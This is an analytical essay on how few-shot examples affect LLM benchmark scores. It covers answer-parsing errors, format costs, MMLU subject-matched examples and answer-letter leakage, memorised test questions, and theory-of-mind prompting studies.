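- It misread some answers that it did find, including intervals, matrices and percentages.
- It didn't recognise that some answers were equivalent, such as 1/3 and 0.333333.

The new program marked 61 more problems correct per model on average, a gain of 4.66 points. The old program's errors had lowered scores much more for some model families than for others. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models nearly tripled, mostly because DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read. On algebra problems, where answers are often sets, some models gained almost 90 points.

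The rankings also changed, because the old program had lowered some models' scores more than others'. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics table, with models derived from Qwen directly below them. In the overall ranking, which also covers other subjects, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

Before the change, the leaderboard's staff had defended the strict rule. In a thread on the leaderboard's forum, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes pointed out that the instruction-tuned model had done much worse at mathematics than its base model. The staff replied that the tuned model gave good answers but didn't follow the format in the examples, and that they penalised this on purpose. They argued that users need models that can copy a format, for instance to write data in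 a prescribed layout.

A benchmark could reasonably measure the ability to learn from examples. When ChuckMcSneed later raised the same problem in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the staff said the test assessed both mathematics and learning from examples. But the leaderboard reported the result as a single mathematics score. Someone comparing the two versions of Qwen2.5 would have concluded that instruction tuning had ruined the model's mathematics, when it had mainly changed how the model presented its answers. Two separate scores would have avoided this.

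### Hundreds of examples

Using several hundred examples instead of five doesn't necessarily establish the format. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with prompts that held up to 400 examples. The model scored lower with the long prompts than with short ones and made more format errors. The researchers suspect that the long input distracts the model from the required format, and they attribute part of the drop in scores to the format errors.

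Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on a set of competition problems fell from 86.3% with 8 examples to 82.3% with 400, while its score on GSM8K rose slightly, from 94.5% to 95.1%. The first result comes from only 100 test problems, so the drop is about four problems.

Long prompts did help models reply in a readable form in de Wynter's experiments, but those puzzles were unfamiliar, whereas GPT-4.1 could already do the mathematics and was instructed how to end its reply. Honda and colleagues did find eight other reasoning tasks, including sorting words and recognising shapes from code, on which GPT-4.1 improved with 100 or 150 examples. Its average on those tasks rose from 87.1% with eight examples to 91.0%.

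For those tasks, they also had GPT-4.1 condense the examples into a written "cheat sheet", then gave it the sheet with just two examples to show the format. It scored 90.0%, nearly as much as with the full set. This shows that much of what the examples teach about a task can be written out explicitly, in a text that anyone judging a benchmark can read and check for leaks.

### What a strict format costs

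So far, the answer format has mattered because a program had to find the answer. A required format can also make a model reason worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the cost as:

> format tax = score when the model writes freely − score when it must use the format

Ten models had to answer mathematics, science and logic problems in JSON or XML (two layouts that software can read) or in one of two document formats. Without software to enforce the format, the six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average. Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average or gained slightly, while the oldest, GPT-5-nano, lost 5.2 points. Most of the loss remained when the prompt included examples of the format. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step recovered most of it.

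Lee and colleagues took care to separate this loss from failures to read the answer. If a reply broke the required format, their program searched the text for the answer anyway. On the mathematics problems, this search still missed correct answers buried in the formatting, which made the loss look larger than it was, so they had a language model judge those replies.

They also tried software that blocks any word or symbol that would break the format. Across the open models, it raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy under a tolerant scoring program fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Under a strict program like the old leaderboard's, the same change would have looked like a large gain in ability.

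Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss in accuracy depends on how much spare capacity a model has. Fan gave four models 100 of the hardest MATH problems and asked for a long JSON reply with separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step. As a control, Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows percentage accuracy for the three models with complete results.

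| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the same JSON format changed each model's score by no more than 4 points, which fits Fan's explanation. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points on the hard problems even though none of its replies ran out of space, which also fits.

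Haiku, by contrast, lost points mostly because nearly half of its JSON replies hit the length limit. When Fan quadrupled the limit, its score rose to 84.0%, leaving a loss of under 5 points. Sonnet's apparent immunity is also uncertain. In a separate experiment it scored 93% with the long JSON format, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated this later. Fan blames a change in how the provider ran the model. Yet Sonnet's scores in the other formats hadn't moved, so its tolerance of the long format may be less dependable than the table suggests.

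Opus 4.7, a stronger model, scored 96.2% when writing freely and 91.0% in JSON on 133 harder competition problems. It solved ten problems only when writing freely and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. Fan also found that weaker models recovered most of their loss when they reasoned first and formatted afterwards, so the two studies agree more on the remedy than on which models need it.

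The most useful result for few-shot prompts involves a much simpler format. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON that contained only the answer, it scored 17%. With an added field for reasoning, it scored 58.7%, slightly more than with no format at all. Few-shot examples that contain only a question and a bare answer can also lower the score, even when every answer is readable, because they make the model less likely to reason before it answers.

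### When a gain is only a gain in readable answers

A few-shot gain on a reasoning test comes from more readable answers if the replies without examples already contained the right answers but the scoring program missed them. The most direct check is to rescore both sets of replies with a program that accepts any clear statement of the answer. After a correction of this kind, the advantage of examples disappeared for most of the newer models that Cheng and colleagues tested but remained for the weaker ones, whose gain was therefore real. A full check also has to separate the valid-answer rate from accuracy, using arithmetic explained in a later section.

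Rescoring can't correct answers that are wrong because the model didn't reason. Text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% on MultiArith without examples, even though the prompt already asked for a number. A fair comparison therefore lets the model reason when it has no examples and tells it how to end its reply. On MultiArith, that reduces the advantage of matched examples from 70.5 points to 9.5.

Any gain that remains after both corrections comes from something else in the examples, which could be a legitimate demonstration of how to approach the problem or a hint about the answers in that category. Borrowed examples can help distinguish the two if they have the same answer format as the matched examples and differ only in subject. MMLU, discussed in Case 3, makes this comparison easier because all its questions are multiple-choice.

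## Case 3: MMLU and its five examples from the same school subject

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models. It has 14,042 test questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. The standard prompt puts five solved questions from the same subject before the test question, so the examples match the test category.

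### The standard prompt

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected nearly 16,000 questions, partly from practice exams. They used five questions in each subject as few-shot examples, 1,540 for adjusting settings, and the rest for the test. The 285 examples are public and fixed, so every model is normally given the same five before an astronomy question. A few test questions have identical wording, and Stanford AIMS's *MMLU*, an entry in a database of test results, counts 13,937 distinct test questions.

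A prompt for an astronomy question looks like this, with invented questions and four of the examples left out.

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.
>
> Which planet is closest to the Sun?
>
> A. Venus; B. Mercury; C. Mars; D. Earth
>
> Answer: B
>
> Which planet has the shortest day?
>
> A. Jupiter; B. Earth; C. Venus; D. Neptune
>
> Answer:

The usual scoring method takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability after the last "Answer:". But some companies don't reveal these probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a version that keeps the five examples per subject but has the model write out the letter. In that version, the examples also have to show the model the answer format. Five examples are still the default in EvalScope, a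 toolkit for running benchmarks.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) notes that MMLU has become too easy for the best models. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects and up to ten options per question. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 1 point on MMLU and by 9 points on MMLU-Pro.

Prompts for MMLU-Pro can follow the same practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of memorised test questions, starts its prompt for a biology question with five solved biology questions. The match is looser than in MMLU, which separates high-school biology from college biology. However, Qin and colleagues used no examples on MMLU or MMLU-Pro when they measured the models' scores.

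### Examples from other subjects

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of examples on all of MMLU. They tested 11 models from the Phi, Yi, Mistral and Llama 2 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models and four had further training as assistants. The researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

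In one condition, the five examples came from a different subject. The researchers avoided closely related subjects, so a high-school mathematics question never followed college mathematics examples. In another condition, GPT-4 had written the examples, which were trivial questions that any chatbot should be able to answer. The table shows percentage scores, averaged over three sets of trivial examples and two versions of the other-subject prompt.

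| Examples in the prompt | All 11 models | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 41.8 | 59.6 | 53.5 | 73.4 |
| Trivial questions | 56.0 | 43.6 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 72.6 |
| Another subject | 56.8 | 44.1 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 73.8 |
| Same subject | 58.8 | 45.9 | 62.4 | 54.0 | 76.4 |

Trivial examples show the layout and the form of the answer but nothing useful about the exam. Examples from another subject add real exam questions of realistic difficulty. Only same-subject examples can add anything specific to the subject. Two subtractions therefore separate format from subject:

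> effect of format = score with trivial examples − score without examples
>
> effect of subject match = score with same-subject examples − score with other-subject examples

The average effect of format was −0.6 points, which is unsurprising because the scoring method already restricts the model to four letters. Llama 2 7B was the exception, gaining 1.0 to 2.7 points from trivial examples.

The average effect of subject match is 2.0 points, or about 275 questions, and the effect on individual models ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points. On a test of this length, chance could explain a gap of 0.3 points but not one of 2 points.

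With examples from another subject, Llama 2 7B scored about halfway between its scores with no examples and with same-subject examples. The other six base models kept between 2% and 27% of their gain from same-subject examples, so most of that gain depended on the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues describe the base models' scores as halfway, which fits only Llama 2 7B, and infer that the models use examples for both format and subject knowledge.

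Three of the four assistant models did worse with examples from other subjects than with no examples. For these three, part of the gap between scores with same-subject and other-subject examples exists because the other-subject examples lowered the score. The comparison has to include scores without examples to show this.

It is harder to say what the subject match supplies. When the researchers removed the subject's name from the first line of the prompt, no model's score changed by more than 0.6 points, with or without examples, so the name doesn't explain the benefit. The examples might instead supply a fact or formula that the test question needs, show the style and level of that exam, or reveal which letters are often right. Supplying a needed fact or formula would be a real leak of subject knowledge, while a human candidate would learn an exam's style from past papers.

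Changing the subject of the examples barely affected the ranking. Llama 2 13B Chat moved up two places in one version and one place in the other, passing models with similar scores. Other small changes to the test, such as replacing the answer letters with rare symbols, moved some models by several places. The stable ranking is useful to someone choosing between models, but it is weak evidence of construct validity, because a leak that raised every score by two points would leave the ranking unchanged.

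### When a fifth example lowers the score

Examples can have much larger effects when the model has to write its answer. In *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a test modelled on MMLU, with 26,698 multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese. Many are about Hong Kong's law, history and popular culture. They gave 20 models between zero and five examples and used a program to find the chosen option in each reply. The table shows percentage scores for four of the models.

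| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.7 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 47.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B Chat | 52.5 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 45.1 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 42.1 |

Most models' scores, including GPT-4o's, changed little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 16 points when the researchers added a fifth example. Many of its replies were apologies for not understanding the query, with requests for more details. Cao and colleagues suggest that the additional examples confused the model.

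An apology contains no answer, so the program would count it as wrong. If the model had still been right in 66.7% of the replies that did contain an answer, apologies in 29% of cases would be enough to lower its score to 47.4%. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the model knew less about Hong Kong after reading five examples. It is unclear why the model apologised.

The measured effect of examples also depends here on how many are compared with none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2 points higher with one example than with none, but far lower with five. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by almost 5 points with one example and recovered with two, which again looks more like unstable handling of the prompt than a change in knowledge.

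### What the answer letters give away

Same-subject examples could also reveal which letter to guess. In high-school statistics, four of MMLU's five examples have the answer D, as do 102 of the 216 test questions (47%). A model that knew no statistics but copied the most common letter in its examples would do almost twice as well as chance. Alzahrani and colleagues list the letters for every subject, so readers can repeat the calculation for other subjects.

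| Subject | Answers to the five examples | Score from copying the commonest letter |
|---|---|---|
| High-school statistics | Four D, one C | 102 of 216 (47%) |
| Professional medicine | Four D, one C | 122 of 272 (45%) |
| Elementary mathematics | Four B, one A | 97 of 378 (26%) |
| Formal logic | Three C, one B, one D | 19 of 126 (15%) |

The examples in elementary mathematics are just as lopsided as those in statistics, but copying B gains almost nothing because the test answers there are more evenly divided. In formal logic, copying does worse than chance. Lopsided examples give away answers only if the test answers are lopsided in the same direction.

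A model that copied the most common answer letter in each subject's five examples would score about 25.5% over all 57 subjects, if it split its guesses evenly when two letters tied. Random guessing would score 25%. Always answering D, regardless of the examples, would score 26.9%, so copying from the matched examples isn't the best simple guessing strategy.

The gain is smaller still for a model that knows some of the answers. Suppose a model knows half the statistics answers and guesses the rest. It would score 62.5% in that subject with random guesses and about 73.6% by copying D. That is a big difference for anyone who reports a separate statistics score, but statistics makes up only 1.5% of the benchmark, and the overall score would rise by less than 0.2 points. So copying letters can't explain much of the two-point effect of subject match.

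These figures show what a model could gain by copying, but they don't measure any actual effect on models, and a model might not copy at all.

Shuffling the answer options would remove that opportunity, because each letter would then be right about equally often. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the test questions' options but kept the standard five-example prompt. Llama 3 70B Instruct got 80.3% of questions right in the original order, but only 75.3% right both in that order and after a shuffle. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the figures were 54.7% and 39.8%.

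Those falls don't measure a letter leak. The new count can never exceed the original score, so any model that sometimes guesses will score lower. Shuffling may also make the questions slightly harder. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of the questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from lowest to highest, which shuffling destroys.

### Whether models copy the letters

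Alzahrani and colleagues tested for copying by giving all five examples the same answer letter and leaving the test questions unchanged. They report that every model lost between 12 and 28 points, and they conclude that models pick up patterns in the example answers. But their comparison is seriously flawed because the fixed-letter scores come from just three subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts), while the baseline scores come from all 57, most of which are easier.

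The paper also gives the models' ordinary five-example scores on the same three subjects, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | Ordinary examples, all 57 subjects | Ordinary examples, three subjects | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 34B | 76.4 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
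| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |

Yi 34B's reported loss of about 27 points disappears. It scored 49.3% on these subjects with ordinary examples and between 48.7% and 50.3% with a fixed letter. Across all 11 models, the changes range from a loss of 11.3 points to a gain of 2.0, with an average loss of 1.4. The three subjects have only 300 questions in total, so one point is three questions, and most of these changes could be due to chance.

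The largest loss may still be real. Llama 2 7B scored 22.0% when all its examples had the answer A. It would have scored about 20% by answering A every time.

But a steady score doesn't prove that a model ignores the letters. A model that picks C more often after seeing five Cs will gain on questions where C is right and lose on others, and the gains and losses can cancel out. The researchers also ran a test that avoids this problem. They moved the right answer to each test question to the same letter as in the examples, so a model that simply copied that letter would score 100%.

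The paper's baselines for this test, too, come from the whole benchmark. The scores themselves appear to come from the three subjects, since they are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, as scores on 300 questions must be. If so, the nine listed models averaged 42% over the four letters, compared with 38% with ordinary examples. Mistral 7B rose from 41% to 60%, so it apparently used the shared letter. Yi 6B fell from 41% to 34%.

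Preferences for particular letters make these results hard to interpret. Llama 2 7B scored 79.0% when the examples and the test answers were all A, but 23.7% when they were all D. Some of this preference exists without examples, since with none the same model scored 66.4% on the full benchmark when every right answer was A and 23.4% when every right answer was D. Models do sometimes follow the letter their examples share, but most of these models did so far less consistently than the small base models that called dogs cats in Case 1.

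Copying becomes almost complete when the example is the test question itself. Llama 2 13B scored 52.1% with no examples, 96.6% when the researchers put the test question and its right answer in the prompt as a single example, and 12.8% when they gave the question with a wrong answer. A sensible benchmark doesn't include its test questions among the examples, but a model may have seen those questions and their answers during training.

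### Test questions recited from memory

Qin and colleagues use the word "benchleaking" for test questions that enter a model's training data. To look for it, they gave each model some solved examples and a test question in the ordinary few-shot layout. Base models tend to add further questions after an answer, so the researchers switched off the signals that normally end a reply and let the model keep writing until it reached a length limit.

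They compared everything the model wrote with the rest of the test set. For a multiple-choice benchmark, a match had to include the complete question, all the options and the right answer, ignoring only capitals and spacing. Matches to the question in the prompt or to the solved examples did not count. A model is very unlikely to produce such a match by inventing a plausible question.

In one case, the researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base MMLU's five abstract-algebra examples and the first test question in that subject. The model answered the question and then wrote out the next three test questions in order, with their options and correct answers. The table shows the percentage of each test set that four base models reproduced. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

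| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.9 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

The 6.9% for MMLU is about 970 questions, and the true share of memorised questions may be higher. The MMLU and MMLU-Pro runs stopped after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the OpenBookQA and HumanEval runs continued for up to 1,024. A long question with all its options might not fit in 256 tokens. ERNIE reproduced the wording of 11.3% of MMLU questions when the researchers didn't require the options and answer to match.

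Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong to estimate how much those questions contributed to the scores. ERNIE's MMLU score fell from 86.9% to 80.6%. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models.

Marking all leaked questions wrong is a harsh correction, because ERNIE might have answered many of them correctly without having seen them. Leaving them out gives an MMLU score of about 86.5%, almost the same as the original. That correction may be too lenient, since ERNIE could have memorised other questions that it never recited. It is therefore uncertain how much the leak inflated the MMLU score, though the evidence that test questions entered the training data is strong.

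The study also doesn't show that the five examples raised the MMLU score, because the recitations came from runs with five examples, while the MMLU scores came from separate runs with an instruction and no examples. The experiment does show that a standard few-shot layout can lead a model to recite memorised text.

MMLU's five examples for each subject are public and fixed, so they could cue a model to recall test answers it saw in training. Anyone can publish the standard prompt together with the test questions and answers, and a developer may then collect that text for training. When the model is later tested, the five examples match the start of a document it was trained on. Newly written examples would not provide this cue.

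However, the test question may be a stronger cue than the examples. When given HumanEval's problem 66, ERNIE went on to generate problems 67 to 70, so its continuation evidently depended on the problem in the prompt. Repeating the experiment with newly written examples would show how much the familiar ones contribute.

A model that has memorised the answer to a test question can still give it after examples from another subject, or after no examples. The small gap that Alzahrani and colleagues found between scores with same-subject and other-subject examples therefore doesn't rule out that memorised answers raised both.

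## Case 4: theory-of-mind stories with matched and unmatched examples

Taking the examples from a different school subject lowered MMLU scores by about two points. Theory-of-mind stories should be more sensitive to the choice of examples, because one worked example can spell out the inference that the whole test is about. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested this most directly in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*. When they gave GPT-4 two solved false-belief stories and told it to think step by step, its score rose from about 79% to 100%. On the stories it had failed, examples unrelated to beliefs also helped.

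### Sixteen stories and four prompts

The test stories came from brain-imaging research. Sixteen are about what somebody believes, expects or will find. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister later puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah, when she gets ready for a dance, assumes the shoes are under the dress. The 16 control stories, which the researchers call photo scenarios, are mostly about pictures, maps and recordings that may be out of date. In one, someone photographs an apple on a tree, and the wind then blows the apple off. The question is whether the photograph shows the apple on the tree. All the questions have yes-or-no answers.

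The researchers tested four OpenAI models: Davinci-2 (the text-davinci-002 of Case 2), Davinci-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They used four prompts. One contained only the story and question, and the others added "Let's think step by step", two chain-of-thought examples, or both. Each model answered each story 20 times per prompt, giving 320 replies.

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey scored the replies by hand. They accepted a reply if it reached the right conclusion or gave the right reasoning as one of several possibilities, and they marked inconclusive replies wrong. Inconclusive replies were hard to tell apart from acceptable ones. They accepted a reply saying that what Sarah assumed was unclear and depended on whether her sister had told her, but rejected another that also called it unclear. They published the raw replies, so others can rescore them.

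The researchers also tested 125 people, who got 87% of the belief questions right. These people had 18 seconds to read each story, which disappeared before the question came up, whereas the models could still use the story when answering. The researchers warn against comparing the models with people directly, so GPT-4's 100% doesn't show that it understands people better than humans do.

### What the sentence and the examples each added

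The table shows percentage scores on the belief stories, calculated from the gains that Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey report. Where they give no exact figure, the table shows a range.

| Model | Story and question only | "Let's think step by step" | Two examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79 | 89 | 89 to 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50 | 56 | 75 | 91 |
| Davinci-3 | 63 | 63 to 83 | 63 to 83 | 83 |
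| Davinci-2 | 68 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The sentence alone gave GPT-4 about half of its gain, and the examples added another 11 points. The examples helped GPT-3.5-Turbo much more, adding 35 points when the sentence was already in the prompt. Davinci-2 was the only one of the four that OpenAI hadn't trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of replies guide the training. The researchers suggest that this training may be what lets a model use such prompts.

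The study has no condition in which the examples give only answers, so we can't tell whether the models benefited from the reasoning in the examples or from seeing how a reply should end.

The gains also come from very few stories. GPT-4 had room to improve on only four of the 16, and Davinci-3 on only six. Without help, GPT-4 averaged 16% on the four stories it failed. Its overall score was 79%, which is what it would get with the other 12 right every time. Davinci-3 failed its six stories in all 20 runs, and getting the other ten right would give it 62.5%.

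The researchers repeated each of the 16 stories 20 times and treated each repetition as a separate participant when they calculated statistical significance. Repetition doesn't add stories to the sample, so their tests show that the gains on these 16 stories are repeatable, but not that the same prompts would help with new stories.

### Two examples that end in "No"

In the first example, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves, and Ian eats it and fills the dish with spaghetti. The question is whether Anne thinks the dish contains spaghetti. In the second, some girls put ice cream in the freezer and go to bed, and a power cut melts it. The question is whether they believe, when they get up, that it has melted. Both worked answers reason that the person missed the event and so doesn't know about it, and both conclude with "No".

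The right answer for Sarah's shoes is "Yes", so a model that copied the examples' final word, "No", would get that story wrong. The full test has eight "Yes" answers and eight "No" answers, so copying "No" every time would score 50% and can't explain the scores of 83% to 100%.

A model could still have copied the reasoning. In ten of the 16 stories, somebody is unaware of a fact and the question is what they believe. In five others, somebody finds the result of an event they missed. For instance, a bear drinks the campers' soda at night, and in the morning they find none in the cooler. In the remaining story, a man spots his lost keys himself. A model that always reasoned "this person doesn't know, so nothing has changed for them" would get the other six stories wrong and score no more than 63%.

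Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey similarly argue that the models can't simply have copied the reasoning in the examples, because some test stories need a different kind of reasoning.

Without examples, GPT-4 already correctly answered the stories that need a different kind of reasoning. The four it failed all depend on somebody not knowing something. Pam is at work when her tulips bloom, Lisa has left the beach when Jacob wakes up, Jill doesn't know that the cashier made the wrong coffee, and George doesn't know that Amy walked to work. The examples demonstrate the reasoning step that these stories need, though George's story also requires him to interpret a dark bedroom. Five of the six stories that Davinci-3 failed also depend on somebody not knowing something. We can therefore learn little from the variety of the full test about how the examples produced the gain.

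### Examples with no beliefs in them

The researchers' follow-up experiment is better evidence. They reasoned that if the models were copying steps from the false-belief examples, examples that didn't involve beliefs shouldn't help. They tried three kinds of examples on the stories that GPT-4 and Davinci-3 had failed.

| Kind of example | What the two examples show | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | A person who missed an event doesn't know about it | No, No |
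| Photo | An old map or satellite picture shows a place as it was before a change | Yes, No |
| Inferential | Events have consequences: a guest changes her dress during a party, and a woman takes her roommate's lunch by mistake | No, No |

All three kinds of examples raised both models' average scores. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey concluded that the examples seem to prompt a general tendency to reason before answering, and that the models weren't merely copying the demonstrated steps.

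The choice of stories makes this result look stronger than it is. Davinci-3 had scored zero on its six stories, so changing the prompt couldn't lower its score. In one of the arithmetic experiments in Case 2, examples introduced almost as many errors as they fixed, and a retest of only the failed problems would have missed the new errors. GPT-4 got every story right with the full prompt, so the matched examples and the sentence together introduced no new errors. The researchers didn't check whether the photo and inferential examples introduced any, because they tried those only on the failed stories.

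The three kinds of examples also share a layout, which the experiment didn't require. Each one goes over the events, draws a conclusion and then gives its answer after the words "So, the answer is:". This layout could explain why all three kinds helped. That fits the researchers' own explanation, since the layout puts the reasoning before the answer. Testing a pair of examples with the same closing words but no reasoning would have shown which part mattered.

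The photo examples are also a problem because they resemble the belief stories more than they seem to. An old map shows an island as it used to be, much as Sarah's belief reflects where her shoes used to be. Sahin and colleagues found shared machinery for the two cases. They measured how the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, differs between photographs that are out of date and ones that aren't. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it read belief stories shifted its answers slightly more than adding the equivalent difference taken from belief stories. Even a pattern taken from Python code, in which one variable keeps an old value after another changes, had about three-quarters of the effect.

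The result suggests that an example about an outdated map can demonstrate the same step as one about an outdated belief. The photo examples are therefore a poor test of whether the models copied that step. However, the stories in that study were simple, and OpenAI's 2023 models may work differently.

The inferential examples are a better test. They ask what actually happened, and neither answer depends on what anyone believes. Both also end in "No", while the right answer is "Yes" for five of the six stories that Davinci-3 failed, so copying that answer would have kept its score low. The improvement with these examples is the best evidence in the study that a model needed only prompting to reason. It comes from one pair of examples and nine different stories, one of which both models failed.

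The researchers also reversed the experiment, putting the false-belief examples, with the step-by-step sentence, before eight stories that aren't about beliefs. Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo improved again, which they took as a sign that the benefit extends to other kinds of inference. But the natural answer to seven of the eight questions is "No", as it is in both examples. A model that copied "No" every time would score 87.5%, so this result is much weaker evidence than the follow-up on the failed stories.

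### Replies that reach no verdict

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain of 41 points was the largest and is also the hardest to interpret. Without examples, the model often replied that the story didn't give enough information, which Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey cite as the main reason for its low score. They left the model out of the follow-up because its replies needed too much interpretation.

They don't say how many replies were inconclusive, and how to interpret the gain depends on that number. The model got about 160 of its 320 replies wrong. If 120 of those were inconclusive, 160 of the 200 replies that gave a verdict were right, or 80%, and most of the gain came from a change in answering style. If only 40 were inconclusive, 57% of the verdicts were right, and the prompt must have corrected many wrong conclusions.

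The pattern of gains suggests that style mattered. "Let's think step by step", which tells the model to reason but not to decide, added 6 points, while the two examples, which both end with a definite answer, added 25. But an inconclusive reply doesn't show that the model had inferred the answer and was only being cautious. A model that says it can't tell what Sarah assumes may have failed to work out that she doesn't know about the move.

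A length limit may also have played a part. The researchers cut off replies after 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, so a model that reasoned at length could run out of space before reaching a conclusion. Short examples would discourage long reasoning.

An instruction to finish with "yes" or "no" would have removed much of this uncertainty, but the prompts without examples didn't include one. *PICTURE* (2026), a later study of prompting for theory of mind, instead separates the final answer from the reasoning. It has the model write out its reasoning, then asks it the same question again with that reasoning included.

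### Matched examples that hardly helped

A year earlier, matched examples had barely helped GPT-3. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested it on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which people enter and leave rooms while others move objects. The model had to choose between an object's original and final location. With 2 to 24 examples, it correctly answered 55% to 60% of the questions about people's beliefs, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Using more than four examples did not substantially improve its accuracy.

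The examples were of the same type as the question, such as what one person believes or what one person thinks another believes. Half involved a true belief, for which the right answer was the final location, and half a false belief, for which it was the original location, so the examples didn't reveal which location to choose. Sap and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two locations, which also ruled out inconclusive replies. In these respects their experiment was better protected against both kinds of leak than the one with the lasagna and the ice cream.

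The examples made the factual control questions easier in a way that they didn't for the belief questions. With examples, GPT-3 got 90% to 100% of the factual questions right, which the researchers contrast with its poor results on beliefs. But the examples for "Where is the dress really?" all have the object's final location as their answer, and the examples for questions about where an object was at the start all have the original one. A model could get every factual question right by picking the original or final location, whichever the examples used. The wording of each question also specifies which location to give, so GPT-3 may have understood the question instead. Even so, the examples may have exaggerated the gap between its factual and belief results.

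Sap and colleagues point out that shortcuts in the stories would be a bigger problem if their paper claimed that GPT-3 had theory of mind. GPT-3 scored badly on beliefs despite possible shortcuts, so its ability is, if anything, lower than its score suggests.

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey attribute the difference between the two studies to the reasoning in their examples, because the examples in the 2022 experiment contained only answers. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, stories and scoring methods. In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added results for newer models, which saw no examples and had to reply with the letter of an answer. GPT-4 got 59% of the belief questions right, compared with about 79% on the 16 short stories, also without examples. Examples can't explain this 20-point gap, which is almost as large as GPT-4's whole gain from better prompting.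 To isolate the effect of the reasoning, someone would have to give the same model the same stories with both kinds of examples.

### Does prompting reveal the ability or supply it?

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey argue that a model may be able to reason about beliefs but do so only when given a suitable prompt. They consider their results inconsistent with Sap and colleagues' view that these models lack the ability, but add that their data can't show whether a model has a mental faculty for it.

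The evidence that prompting reveals an ability the model already had comes mostly from prompts that contain nothing about beliefs. Adding "Let's think step by step" recovered 10 of the 21 points GPT-4 was missing, and the inferential examples also helped. These prompts didn't supply whatever the model used to solve those stories.

The matched examples are different because they include the hardest step. In a prompting method called SimToM, the model first lists the events that a character knows about and then answers using only those. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), reports that current models could nearly solve ToMi if they did the first part perfectly, so most of the difficulty is evidently in working out who knows what. The lasagna example works this out for Anne. As with the notebook prompt, a right answer about Sarah therefore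 doesn't show that the model would have taken that step without being shown it.

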